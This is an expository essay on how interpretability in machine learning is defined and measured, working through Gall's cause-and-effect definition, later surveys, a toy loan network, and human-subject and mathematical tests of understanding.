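# Interpretability in machine learning as observable cause and effect: definitions and measures

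## The causal definition and the terms it uses

Machine learning means fitting a computer program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To automate lending, for example, a bank can collect past applications and have a training procedure adjust a large set of numbers until the program's decisions match the recorded ones. Practitioners call the fitted program a model. Some models are small enough to read, such as a short decision tree or a formula that adds up a few weighted inputs. Many of the most accurate models are not, because their decisions depend on thousands or billions of numbers set by training. Interpretability is, roughly, the property that the readable models have and the others lack. Engineers want it so they can find errors, hospitals and regulators want it before they allow a model to be used in patient care, and a rejected loan applicant may want it to learn the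 reason for the rejection.

*Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey of brain-imaging research, reports that as of March 2026 the field still had no formal definition of interpretability or of its near-synonym, explainability. Most of the informal definitions refer to human understanding. One that is often repeated refers instead to cause and effect, which sounds easier to check.

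### Gall's sentence

In *Machine Learning Explainability vs Interpretability* (December 2018), Richard Gall described interpretability as "the extent to which a cause and effect can be observed within a system". He restated this as how well you can predict what will happen if you change the input or the algorithm's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). He described explainability as how far people can put the system's internal mechanics into human terms. Gall illustrated the difference with a school analogy that he admitted was a bit crude. A chemistry experiment is interpretable to a pupil who can see what she is doing, but she can explain it only after she has studied the chemistry behind it.

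The article is trade journalism. Gall managed editorial content at Packt, a publisher of programming books, and wrote it for KDnuggets, a website for data scientists. The article proposes no metric and no procedure for deciding whether anybody has observed a cause. It advises readers to build models that generalise well, pay attention to which input features matter, and try some existing methods that score how much each input contributed to an output. Gall defines explainability by a model's internal mechanics, but a sentence later he describes interpretability as discerning "the mechanics" without knowing why they work. This leaves it unclear whether he is distinguishing the outside of a model from the inside, or seeing a process from knowing why it works.

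### How later writers took it up

A year later, Stoyanovich and Lewis (2019) used nearly the same wording in *Teaching Responsible Data Science*, an academic paper about a course at New York University. They wrote that interpretability concerns whether one can observe a cause and effect within a system, or how far one can predict what will happen given particular inputs or parameters. They credited four earlier works, but Gall is not in their reference list. One of the four is a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, whose definition (the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms) mentions neither cause nor effect. So either both articles took the phrase from a common source, or it passed from Gall's article to the later one without credit. Stoyanovich and Lewis did not rely on this definition, and a few paragraphs later they took interpretability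 to mean a person's or group's ability to understand a model.

Later reviews cite a different version, from *Explainable AI*, a survey by Linardatos, Papastefanopoulos and Kotsiantis (2020, often dated 2021). They drew on Doshi-Velez and Kim and on Tim Miller, who had defined interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. They concluded that the more interpretable a system is, the easier it is to identify cause-and-effect relationships between its inputs and outputs. In image recognition, for example, the cause might be a dominant pattern in the picture and the effect the label that the system gives it. They used explainability to refer to the system's internal logic. Their definition of interpretability is narrower than Gall's because it omits parameters and covers only cause and effect between inputs and outputs, rather than anywhere "within a system".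 They also acknowledged that neither term had a concrete mathematical definition and that no metric had measured either one.

Mohammadkhani, Bommi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering*, gave the same input-output reading. They held that an explainable model is always interpretable, whereas Linardatos and colleagues, in the earlier survey, held that neither property entails the other. They then dropped the distinction because the studies they wanted to collect use the two words interchangeably. Namatēvs, Sudars and Dobrājs (2022), in *Interpretability versus Explainability*, used causal language only for local interpretability, which helps to uncover causal relationships between a specific input and its prediction.

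Writers still cite the causal definition. In *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues (2026) restated the version from Linardatos and colleagues and noted the lack of consensus. For their own review, they defined interpretability as the inherent transparency of a model and explainability as the production of extra information about its decisions. *Interpretability*, an undated glossary entry from the software vendor Domino, keeps Gall's verb, "observe", but specifies that a person must be able to observe cause and effect within the model. It then explains this only in terms of inputs and predictions. Across these works, authors mostly quote or paraphrase the causal definition as background before adopting a different working definition, or none.

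### The two words trade places

*Understanding the difference between interpretability and explainability*, a textbook chapter from Gall's publisher, Packt, defines interpretability as the extent to which humans can understand a model's cause and effect. It warns that many academics reverse its definitions of the two terms, so anyone comparing these sources has to check how each one uses them.

*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), a paper on rating news websites, defines interpretability as how well a human can understand a model's internal mechanics, and explainability as the capacity to give an after-the-fact reason for one output. This moves the internal mechanics from explainability to interpretability. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) similarly calls a model interpretable if a person can follow its decision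 process unaided, and uses explainability for the insight people can still get when the exact logic is too complex to trace. By contrast, *Explain To Decide* (2023) ties interpretability to the relationship between inputs and outputs, much as Linardatos and colleagues do.

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) defines an interpretable model as one that either shows some link between inputs and outputs or has a mechanism that is obvious from its internal structure, but then uses "interpretability" and "explainability" loosely. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, found no agreement on either term and added another pair of definitions, in which explainability supplies insights to an audience that needs them and interpretability is how much sense those insights make given what the audience already knows.

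Readers learn little from the claim "this model is interpretable" unless its author says which parts of the model it covers.

### Networks, interventions and a loan model

A neural network is a model built from many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed rule to the sum and passes the result on. The weights are parameters, which are set by training and normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The number a unit produces is its activation, which changes with the input. Units between the input and the output are hidden units. Researchers often study pieces other than single units, such as a whole layer, a direction in the space of a layer's activations, or an attention head (a part of a language model that moves information from one word's position to another's). A component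 is any piece of a network that an experimenter can read or change.

A bank might use a network with two inputs, A and B, to decide on loans. A is 1 if the applicant has a steady income and 0 if not. B is 1 if the applicant lives in one group of postcodes and 0 if in the other. A and B are each 1 for half of all applicants, and A = B for 90% of applicants. Three hidden units copy the inputs, with h1 = A, h2 = A and h3 = B. The output is y = max(h1, h2), and the bank approves the loan if y = 1.

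| A (income) | B (postcode) | h1 | h2 | h3 | y | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 45% |

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. The standard notation is do(h := v), for setting h to v. Take an applicant with A = 0 and B = 0, whom the bank turns down. Under do(A := 1), h1 and h2 both become 1, and y becomes 1. Under do(B := 1), h3 becomes 1, but the rule for y makes no use of h3, so y stays at 0. The other three kinds of applicant give the same pattern: changing A always changes y and changing B never does. In this network, then, income is a cause of approval and postcode is not, even though the two go together for most of the people who apply. (Approval and postcode therefore go together too,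 which is an association and no evidence of what an intervention would do.)

The tool for keeping track of such claims is the structural causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. For the loan network the equations are

h1 := A, h2 := A, h3 := B, y := max(h1, h2),

with A and B arriving from outside. The sign := matters, because these are instructions with a direction. Setting h1 by hand does not reach back and alter A. To intervene on a variable is to strike out its equation, write in a constant, and leave the other equations alone.

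An economist or a doctor has to estimate equations like these from data. A neural network's program specifies them exactly and in full, and anyone with access to the program can intervene on any variable as often as they like. This doesn't make every network perfectly interpretable in Gall's sense, because his definition requires causes to be observed, and nobody can take in billions of equations. How much that matters depends on several things his definition leaves unspecified.

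### What the sentence leaves open

One choice is which variables to count. If only inputs and outputs count, the only causal fact about the loan model is that y follows A, and a few trials are enough to find it. If internal variables count too, an observer must also work out which hidden units carry the influence of income to the decision, and changing A and B alone does not reveal this. Gall's wording suggests including internal variables, but the surveys that followed him mostly considered only inputs and outputs. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025), a paper on testing image models, makes an intermediate choice. It requires the cause and effect of "certain learned factors", which would be something the network learned in training and represents somewhere between its inputs and its output.

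Gall's sentence also doesn't mention an observer. The same paper reports an argument by Zhou and Danks that interpretability is not an intrinsic property of a model, because engineers, users and the people affected by a decision have different goals and need different things from it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) defines interpretability as the degree to which a particular agent gains, and can use, the information in an explanation and in whatever the system discloses. A recent framework, *GFGE* (2026), also defines interpretability through an observer, but it separates the causal evidence that a claim about a model's behavior may need from the requirement that the person receiving the claim can follow it. This separation seems right, because whether do(B := 1) changes y does not depend on the observer, although whether a loan officer can make sense of the result does.

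"The extent to which" implies a scale, and the obvious measure is the share of interventions whose result an observer predicts correctly. Even for the loan model, that share depends on which interventions the tester tries and how often. Suppose an observer wrongly believes that the bank approves only applicants with both A = 1 and B = 1. There are eight possible single changes (four kinds of applicant, two inputs to flip), and she predicts the result correctly for six of them, or 75%. If the tester instead draws applicants at their real frequencies and flips A or B at random, she is right only 55% of the time, because the two changes she gets wrong start from the two most common kinds of applicant. Neither figure is the correct one, so a score for observed cause and effect means little unless the tester reports these choices.

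Observing a cause and predicting an effect are each possible without the other, though Gall treats them as the same achievement. Someone who has copied out the A, B and y columns of the table can predict the effect of every change of input without having seen a single hidden unit. But she can't predict the effect of a change of parameters, which Gall's gloss also includes, such as a change to the weights that feed h2. The opposite case is the usual one in large networks, where a researcher can record every activation, and so observe the whole chain of causes, but still be unable to predict what the model will do with the next input. A test of prediction and a test of observation can therefore rank the same two models differently.

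### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Another ambiguity does more harm in practice because it is easy to miss: "causes" can mean the causes of approval or the causes of repayment. The bank cares about repayment, but the four equations in the loan model describe only the causes of approval. An explanation of why the network approves people can therefore be completely accurate even if the network is wrong about who will repay.

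Some popular definitions confuse cause and effect inside a model with cause and effect in the world. Jonathan Johnson, in *Interpretability vs Explainability*, a post on a software company's blog, writes that interpretability concerns how accurately a model can associate a cause with an effect. One of his examples is whether loud noise speeds up hearing loss, which is a question about the world. A model might help to answer it, but a person could understand every step of the model's computation and still learn nothing reliable about hearing if the training data were poor.

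Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causal models, claims that explanation requires a causal model of the environment and that methods that work only with associations cannot provide it, as *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) reports. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who take networks apart to find out how they compute, look for causes inside the network instead. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines their goal as explanations of the model itself that are causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

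Gall's phrase "within a system" fits this second sense better, as does the loan example so far. The effect of changing an applicant's postcode can depend on which sense is meant. If a clerk edits B on the form, the decision stays the same. If the applicant moves house, she may find a steady job in the new district, in which case A also changes and the bank approves the loan. The network's equations are the same in both cases. The difference comes from how postcode and income affect each other outside the network, which experiments on the network alone cannot determine.

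## Interpretability as a person's understanding, and tests with people

Several of the best-known definitions of interpretability depend on a person's understanding. Changing an applicant's postcode doesn't affect the loan model's decision, but under these definitions that fact counts for little until a person understands it. Researchers can therefore test interpretability in this sense with people, and the results have been less favourable to transparent models than intuition suggests.

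### Definitions that need a person

Tim Miller defines interpretability as a person's understanding of the cause of a decision. Christoph Molnar likes this definition, but in the chapter *Interpretability* of his online textbook he also gives another, which he credits to Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo. The second definition measures interpretability by how consistently a person can predict the model's result.

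A person can meet either definition without meeting the other. A loan officer who has only handled applicants with A = B can predict every decision she sees without knowing whether it depends on income or postcode. A rejected applicant who has read her own file may know why the bank turned her down but be unable to predict its decisions about anyone else.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that much of the field relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and they wanted working definitions derived from experiments. Their own definition, however, requires only terms that a human can understand. They also thought that many systems don't need to be interpretable. A machine that sorts mail by postal code doesn't, for example, because people have tested such machines thoroughly in real use. In their view, interpretability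 is needed when designers can't fully specify what they want, as when a bank wants "fair" decisions but has no complete formula for fairness.

### Lipton's categories

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that the word "interpretability" covers several different ideas and that anyone making a claim about it should say which one they mean. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is whatever else people can learn from a model after training.

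He divided transparency into three kinds. A model has simulatability if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency is about the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, leads to a single solution, but they had no such guarantee for deep networks. The loan model is easy to simulate with a pencil. It is also decomposable, since h1 and h2 both mean "has a steady income" and h3 means "lives in the first group of postcodes". We can't judge its algorithmic transparency from its four equations, because they don't show how the bank trained it.

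Post-hoc explanations include written reasons, pictures of what a network responds to, lists of similar past cases, and simple models fitted around a single input. Some need no access to the model's internals. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose the moves in a game and another put the strategy into words. The researchers had trained the second model to match what human players said about their own play, so its account could be plausible but have little to do with how the first model chose. He adds that people are interpretable only in this post-hoc sense, since they give reasons for what they do but nobody can step through the calculations of a brain.

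Gall's phrase about cause and effect "within a system" sits closest to simulatability and decomposability. The scoring methods that his article recommends are post-hoc.

### Explaining, interpreting and understanding

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, deny that neural networks are hard to explain. Their example is an 18-layer network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms. To explain why it put an image in a category, you can list the input values, every weight and every connection, add the rule that the network picks the most probable category, and deduce the result. You can also describe the same run as a chain of causes, with each unit passing a signal to the next. Both fit standard philosophical accounts of explanation. A longer explanation is still an explanation, though it is harder to understand. On their view, understanding something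 requires both an explanation of it and some grasp of that explanation, and this grasp varies from person to person.

Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into a more understandable one. For example, the loan model's four equations reduce to "the network approves people with a steady income", because h1 and h2 both copy A and so max(h1, h2) is just A. A local interpretation, such as "the bank turned this applicant down because she has no steady income", covers fewer cases. An approximate interpretation replaces the model with a simpler function whose outputs are close to the model's. The rule "approve if B = 1" is simple and agrees with the network for 90% of applicants, so it is a decent approximation if only closeness of outputs counts, but B doesn't cause the network's decisions.

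On this account, what Gall calls interpretability looks more like explanation. Tracing causes through the system gives you something to interpret.

In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, Beisbart and Räz (2022) find the distinction between interpretability and explainability rather stipulative. If networks were already explainable, it would be odd that so many computer scientists work on explaining them. Those researchers want to understand a model and what it does, and they don't usually start with an explanation to simplify. Beisbart and Räz would treat interpretability and explainability as one thing and define both through understanding, which leaves philosophers to work out what it takes to understand a model.

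They also argue that a completely correct explanation of a large network seems too complicated to use, while one simple enough to use is false somewhere. They suggest requiring explanations to be true but letting people gain some understanding from simplified models, as long as people know where those models are wrong. For example, a loan officer can use the 90% postcode rule safely only if she knows that it holds because of who happens to apply.

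*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), published by the American standards agency NIST, makes a different distinction. It defines explanation as an account of the mechanism that produced an output, and interpretation as what the output means to a particular person with a decision to make. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's software detected an irregular fuel flow. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. For a rejected borrower, the explanation would be A = 0, and the interpretation might be that she should apply again once she has a steady job. Broniatowski notes that American credit rules require lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal and to describe accurately the factors they used. A lender therefore can't satisfy these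 rules with an interpretation that is helpful but wrong about the mechanism.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a company publishes all one billion weights of a network. Anyone can then inspect every cause in the network and run any intervention on it. If "can be observed" means that nothing is hidden, the network does as well as possible by the causal definition, but it fails simulatability. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need almost 32 years to work out a single output that used each weight once. Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective, but he thinks human limits allow it to vary by only a few orders of magnitude. Beisbart and Räz argue that scientists who know all of a network's parameters still don't understand it, because they can't easily connect the activity of so many interacting units to features they recognise in the data.

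It is harder to say whether a decision tree with 10,000 nodes is interpretable. A tree sorts cases by asking one yes-or-no question after another, and if this one is balanced, any applicant reaches a decision after 12 or 13 questions. Anybody can therefore trace the cause of one decision in a minute or two, which is enough to meet Miller's definition. But the tree has about 5,000 endpoints, and someone who has traced a hundred different paths has seen only 2% of them. Lipton suggests there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, considers a person's grasp of the whole input-output function and concludes that only small trees are interpretable. You can't infer what a tree does in one region from what it does elsewhere, and a tree that keeps growing can match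 any finite set of data, however irregular.

The linear model with hundreds of weights shows the opposite pattern. Computing the output of one with 300 weights takes 300 multiplications, or five minutes at the same speed. Finding the effect of changing one input takes a single multiplication, and the answer is the same for every applicant. Räz describes this as a route from local to global, because what a person learns by changing the inputs for one applicant holds for all the others. Gall's gloss, about predicting what follows a change of input, therefore suits this model very well. The model would look much worse in a test where people had to give the output itself.

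Räz accepts Lipton's point that people can lose their overall understanding of a linear model as the number of inputs grows. He prefers to say that interpretability declines by degrees, so he doesn't have to specify the number of weights at which a model stops being interpretable. Lipton goes further and says that neither linear models nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a large enough linear model or tree.

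He also complains that the weights in linear models are fragile. The weight that connects vaccination with flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system. Räz sets this complaint aside because it concerns what the model can teach us about flu. I think Räz is right, because the weight still correctly describes what the fitted model does with vaccination, and the mistake would be to read it as a fact about vaccines.

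### Is the missing understanding the network's fault?

The published network is the strongest counterexample to the causal definition. Every cause in it can be observed, but hardly anyone would call it interpretable, so observable causes don't seem to be enough to make a network interpretable.

A defender of the definition can answer that this faults the system for the limits of its audience. The equations are the same whether an expert or a beginner reads them. If interpretability is a property of the model, it should not increase because a user learns more. Erasmus and colleagues would agree about explanation, which on their account doesn't depend on who is listening, and they acknowledge that a radiologist may not understand what an engineer understands.

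This reply works only if the causal definition doesn't depend on an audience, which is difficult because someone has to do the observing. If "can be observed" means only that the numbers are accessible, every network becomes perfectly interpretable once its owner publishes it, and the definition no longer separates readable models from the rest. If it means that a person can understand the causes, the definition depends on a person as much as Miller's does.

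Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, accept that interpretability depends on people and base their research method on this. They treat interpretability as something nobody can set or measure directly. A designer can change the number of inputs or the amount of detail on the screen, and an experimenter can measure what users then manage to do. In their view, interpretability is whatever connects those design choices to what users manage to do. They think what counts as interpretable should depend on how users behave.

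As Beisbart and Räz put it, people differ in which questions they want answered, but whether a given question has been properly answered is a matter of fact. An understanding score applies to a particular combination of model, group of people, task and time limit. It means little unless all four are specified, just as the causal score in the loan example meant little without the list of interventions.

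### Ways to measure understanding

In a forward prediction test, the experimenter shows people an input and asks what the model will output. Their score depends heavily on the choice of inputs. Someone who believes the postcode rule will predict the loan model's output correctly for 90% of its real applicants, but for only 50% if the tester uses equal numbers of the four kinds.

In the counterfactual test that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, people see an input and its output and say what would have to be different for the output to change. Other experimenters change the input themselves and ask people to predict the new output, which is easier to score. The believer in the postcode rule is wrong every time, because she expects the decision to change when the postcode does and to stay the same when income changes. Of all the tests with people, this one is closest to the causal definition, because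 each question describes an intervention on the input.

Error detection tests whether people notice when the model is wrong, which takes knowledge of the world as well as of the model. Lipton retells a case in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but using it to decide who needed treatment would have been dangerous. A doctor who could see how the model used asthma might be expected to object.

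Experimenters can also record how long people take. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that a nurse at a bedside has only moments to follow an explanation, while a scientist with a large data set may have days. Times are useful only alongside a measure of accuracy, because people can answer quickly by guessing.

A final measure is performance on a joint task, where a person and a model work together and the experimenter scores the result. The natural comparisons are with the person alone and the model alone. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the result with how well people do when given explanations written by other people.

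### The apartment experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, on forward prediction, error detection and performance on a joint task. In the first, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Most of them had help from a linear model. For some it used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others eight. Half of these participants saw the model's weights (the "clear" condition) and half saw only its prediction (the "black box"). A fifth group had no model. Everybody could see all eight facts about each apartment, and on every apartment in the experiment the rounded predictions of the two-feature and eight-feature models were meant to agree, so that only the presentation differed. (The researchers managed this for all but one of the unusual apartments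 described below.)

After ten practice apartments, each participant saw twelve new ones. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. If m is the model's prediction, u_m the participant's guess at it, u_a her own estimate and a the actual price, then the researchers measured

- simulation error, |m − u_m|;
- deviation from the model, |m − u_a|;
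- prediction error, |a − u_a|.

People who saw the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions better than any other group did, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. But they did not follow the model any more closely than people followed the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model were more accurate than those without one, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied the model's predictions.

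Participants who saw all eight of the model's weights guessed its predictions less accurately than any other group, including people from whom the researchers had hidden the weights. This bears directly on the causal definition, because the participants who saw the weights had the entire mechanism in front of them and could in principle have computed each prediction exactly. The researchers had not preregistered a hypothesis about this comparison, but their second experiment gave the same result.

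The last two apartments tested whether participants could detect the model's errors. One was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The other was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced both far too high. On the invented apartment, participants who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than those who couldn't. On the real one, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far participants departed from the model's price, but those who saw them gave estimates further from the true price. Participants who had no model estimated the real apartment's price more accurately than those who had one, whether or not the weights were visible.

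The second experiment repeated the first on 750 new people with prices cut to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused people, and found much the same. The third had 1,000 participants and asked for an estimate before and after they saw the model. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|, where u₁ is the earlier estimate, u₂ the later one and m the model's. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $1,000,000 after a model predicts $1,200,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. There was again no meaningful difference between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. But people in the clear conditions were better at correcting the model's mistakes than those in the earlier experiments. The researchers suggest that making a guess first had drawn attention to the unusual apartments. The early guess wasn't the only change, though, because the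 third experiment also mixed those apartments in among the others instead of leaving them until last.

The fourth experiment repeated the original set-up but showed some people a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual. Transparency again made people worse at correcting the model when they didn't see the message, but the difference nearly disappeared when they did. This fits the researchers' explanation that information overload causes people busy with a table of weights to overlook the three bathrooms.

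The experiments undermine the assumption that showing people the causes is bound to help. I would not conclude that transparency generally hides errors, because the effect is based on two apartments, the participants were laypeople paid a small flat fee, and an engineer looking for a bug might use the same weights differently. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a human-centered audit of benchmarks for Shapley values (attribution scores borrowed from game theory), cites the experiments.

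### Do explanations help people predict a neural network?

People can be shown a whole linear model, but for neural networks they usually get a post-hoc explanation. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether five kinds of explanation made two neural networks' outputs easier for people to predict. One network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used census-style records to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

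The first of the five methods, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the network's behavior near a single input and shows the features with the most weight. Anchor gives a rule, and the network nearly always gives the same output for inputs that satisfy it. The prototype method uses a network that classifies each case by its similarity to stored examples, and shows the most similar one. The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits to the input that reverses the output. The fifth method combines the other four into a composite explanation.

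Earlier studies had often let people succeed without understanding the model. For instance, a participant can read the answer off an explanation that includes the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore used cases that had not been explained for the forward test, and altered versions of the explained cases for the counterfactual test. They also included equal numbers of cases that the network got right and wrong, so that knowing the true answer didn't help people guess the network's. Each person took the test first without explanations and then with them, and the change in accuracy measured how much the explanations had helped.

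The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 usable responses. The table shows the changes in percentage points. Its first two columns of results combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
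| Average accuracy before | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes with an asterisk passed the usual 5% test of statistical significance. Even these are weak evidence, because the table contains 20 comparisons and about one would pass by chance if no explanation had any effect. The margins of error are roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, as Hase and Bansal acknowledge. The study is better evidence that none of these methods made the networks easy to predict than that none of them helps.

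In one of their failures, the network had rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, and Anchor's explanation was that single word. The altered sentence replaced it with "teary" and changed two other words, and the network's output became negative. Only 7 of 13 answers to this item were right after people had seen an explanation. The question was about what happens when "bittersweet" is removed, but Anchor's rule only describes what happens while it is present. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to separate sufficient conditions for an output from necessary ones.

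Participants may have struggled in the forward test partly because they had to rely on memory. They could not look back at the explained examples while predicting, and some said they had trouble retaining what they had learned. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) alternated training and testing to reduce this problem. It also reviewed a study in which people predicted a model's output from the explanation alone, with some success. That is a fair test of how much an explanation communicates, but it can't distinguish someone who understands the model from someone who found the answer in the explanation.

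Both sets of experiments used small models and predate today's large language models. Even a linear model with eight inputs overloaded people, so publishing far more detail about a far larger model probably wouldn't help by itself. Neither study can show how much people gain from newer kinds of explanation.

### Why approval is a poor measure

Ratings of explanations are much easier to collect than tests of people's predictions, but in Hase and Bansal's study the ratings did not reliably match the test results. People rated on a seven-point scale how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They rated LIME and the composite explanations highest, but the composite produced no clear improvement in anybody's predictions. On the income records, they gave the lowest ratings to the prototype method, which had the only significant gain in the counterfactual test.

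They then checked whether people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to answer the accompanying counterfactual question correctly. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on the film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on the income records. There could be a small positive relationship, but there is no sign of one strong enough for ratings to replace a test.

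Beisbart and Räz cite findings that hindsight and overconfidence strongly influence the feeling of understanding. They note that philosophers can define understanding without this feeling, for example as the ability to draw correct conclusions about what would happen if things were different. A counterfactual test measures roughly that ability.

Another problem with measuring trust is that more of it isn't always better. In the apartment experiments, participants were right to stay close to the model's predictions for the ten ordinary apartments but not for the two strange ones, so a researcher who scored only deference would have counted the mistake as a success. What people say about trust can also differ from what they do. In the first experiment of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants reported slightly more confidence in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature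 black box (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale), but followed both equally closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was no longer significant. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* mentions a study of a model that guessed people's ages from photographs, in which highlighting the important parts of the picture had no effect on trust.

Using approval as a target is also risky. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. He compared this with college admissions, where officials have credited decisions to "leadership" or "originality" that were really about race or gender. Similarly, a bank that chose its rejection letters by how satisfied applicants were could easily settle on a letter that never mentions income, even when income was the reason for the rejection.

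## Definitions stated in mathematics

Scores from tests with people depend on who took part and which questions they answered. Several researchers have tried to avoid this by defining interpretability with a formula, often one that represents both the user and the model as functions. Readers can check a formula, and the loan network is small enough to do this by hand, but most of the formulas contain little about causes.

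### Matching a person's steps

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, treat the model and the person as two information-processing systems. System B is the model, and system A is the person trying to understand it. If only outputs are visible, B is δ-interpretable by A on an input x when

dist(f_A(x), f_B(x)) < δ,

where f_A and f_B are the two outputs, dist measures how far apart they are, and δ is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. If intermediate results are visible too, and B passes through b₁, b₂, …, b_N (the last being its output), then A must have results a₁, a₂, …, a_N in the same order with

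dist(aᵢ, bᵢ) < δ for every i.

Every step of B must have a matching step in A, but A may have extra steps. The degree of interpretability, u, is the share of inputs for which all this holds.

Suppose a loan officer notes each applicant's income and postcode, then approves those with a steady income. Her income note matches h1 and h2 (if one note may serve for both), her postcode note matches h3, and her decision matches y, so the network is interpretable by her with u = 1. A second officer makes the same decisions without looking at postcodes. He has nothing to match with h3, so for him u = 0. A third officer notes both facts but approves applicants by postcode. Her notes always match the hidden units and her decisions match for 90% of real applicants, so for her u = 0.9. She scores far higher than the second officer despite using the wrong cause, because the definition compares the values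 in the two systems but not how those values depend on each other.

Pan and Zhang admit that nobody can apply the definition to people directly, because nobody can write down system A. A person may recognise a handwritten 4 as one stroke crossing another, as a 1 combined with a plus sign, or at a glance, and the number of such processes may be infinite. Pan and Zhang therefore replace the distance and the tolerance with a user's judgement. They train an image network one layer at a time and ask the user whether each unit corresponds to a meaningful concept. They freeze the accepted units and retrain the others, until the user has accepted every unit or accepts no new ones in a round.

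### Inferring and translating

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, leave out the intermediate steps and add a translation. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of drawing conclusions, and τ a translation from the model's variables into the user's words. The model is interpretable for this user if

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

On the left, the model runs and someone puts its output into words. On the right, someone puts the input into words and the user works out the answer herself. If the two answers always agree, the model has inference equivariance for that user. The table applies this definition to a user who believes "approved if and only if income is steady".

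| A, B | Infer, then translate | Translate, then infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | y = 0, "turned down" | "no steady income, second postcode group", so "turned down" |
| 0, 1 | y = 0, "turned down" | "no steady income, first postcode group", so "turned down" |
| 1, 0 | y = 1, "approved" | "steady income, second postcode group", so "approved" |
| 1, 1 | y = 1, "approved" | "steady income, first postcode group", so "approved" |

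The columns agree in every row, so the network is completely interpretable for her. For someone who believes the postcode rule, the columns agree only in the first and last rows. Barbiero and colleagues would call the network partially interpretable for him. The degree depends on how much weight each row gets, as in the forward prediction test.

The formula has no term for causes. A user who matches the network in every row can predict the effect of any change in input but may know nothing about the hidden units, just like someone who has copied the A, B and y columns of the loan table.

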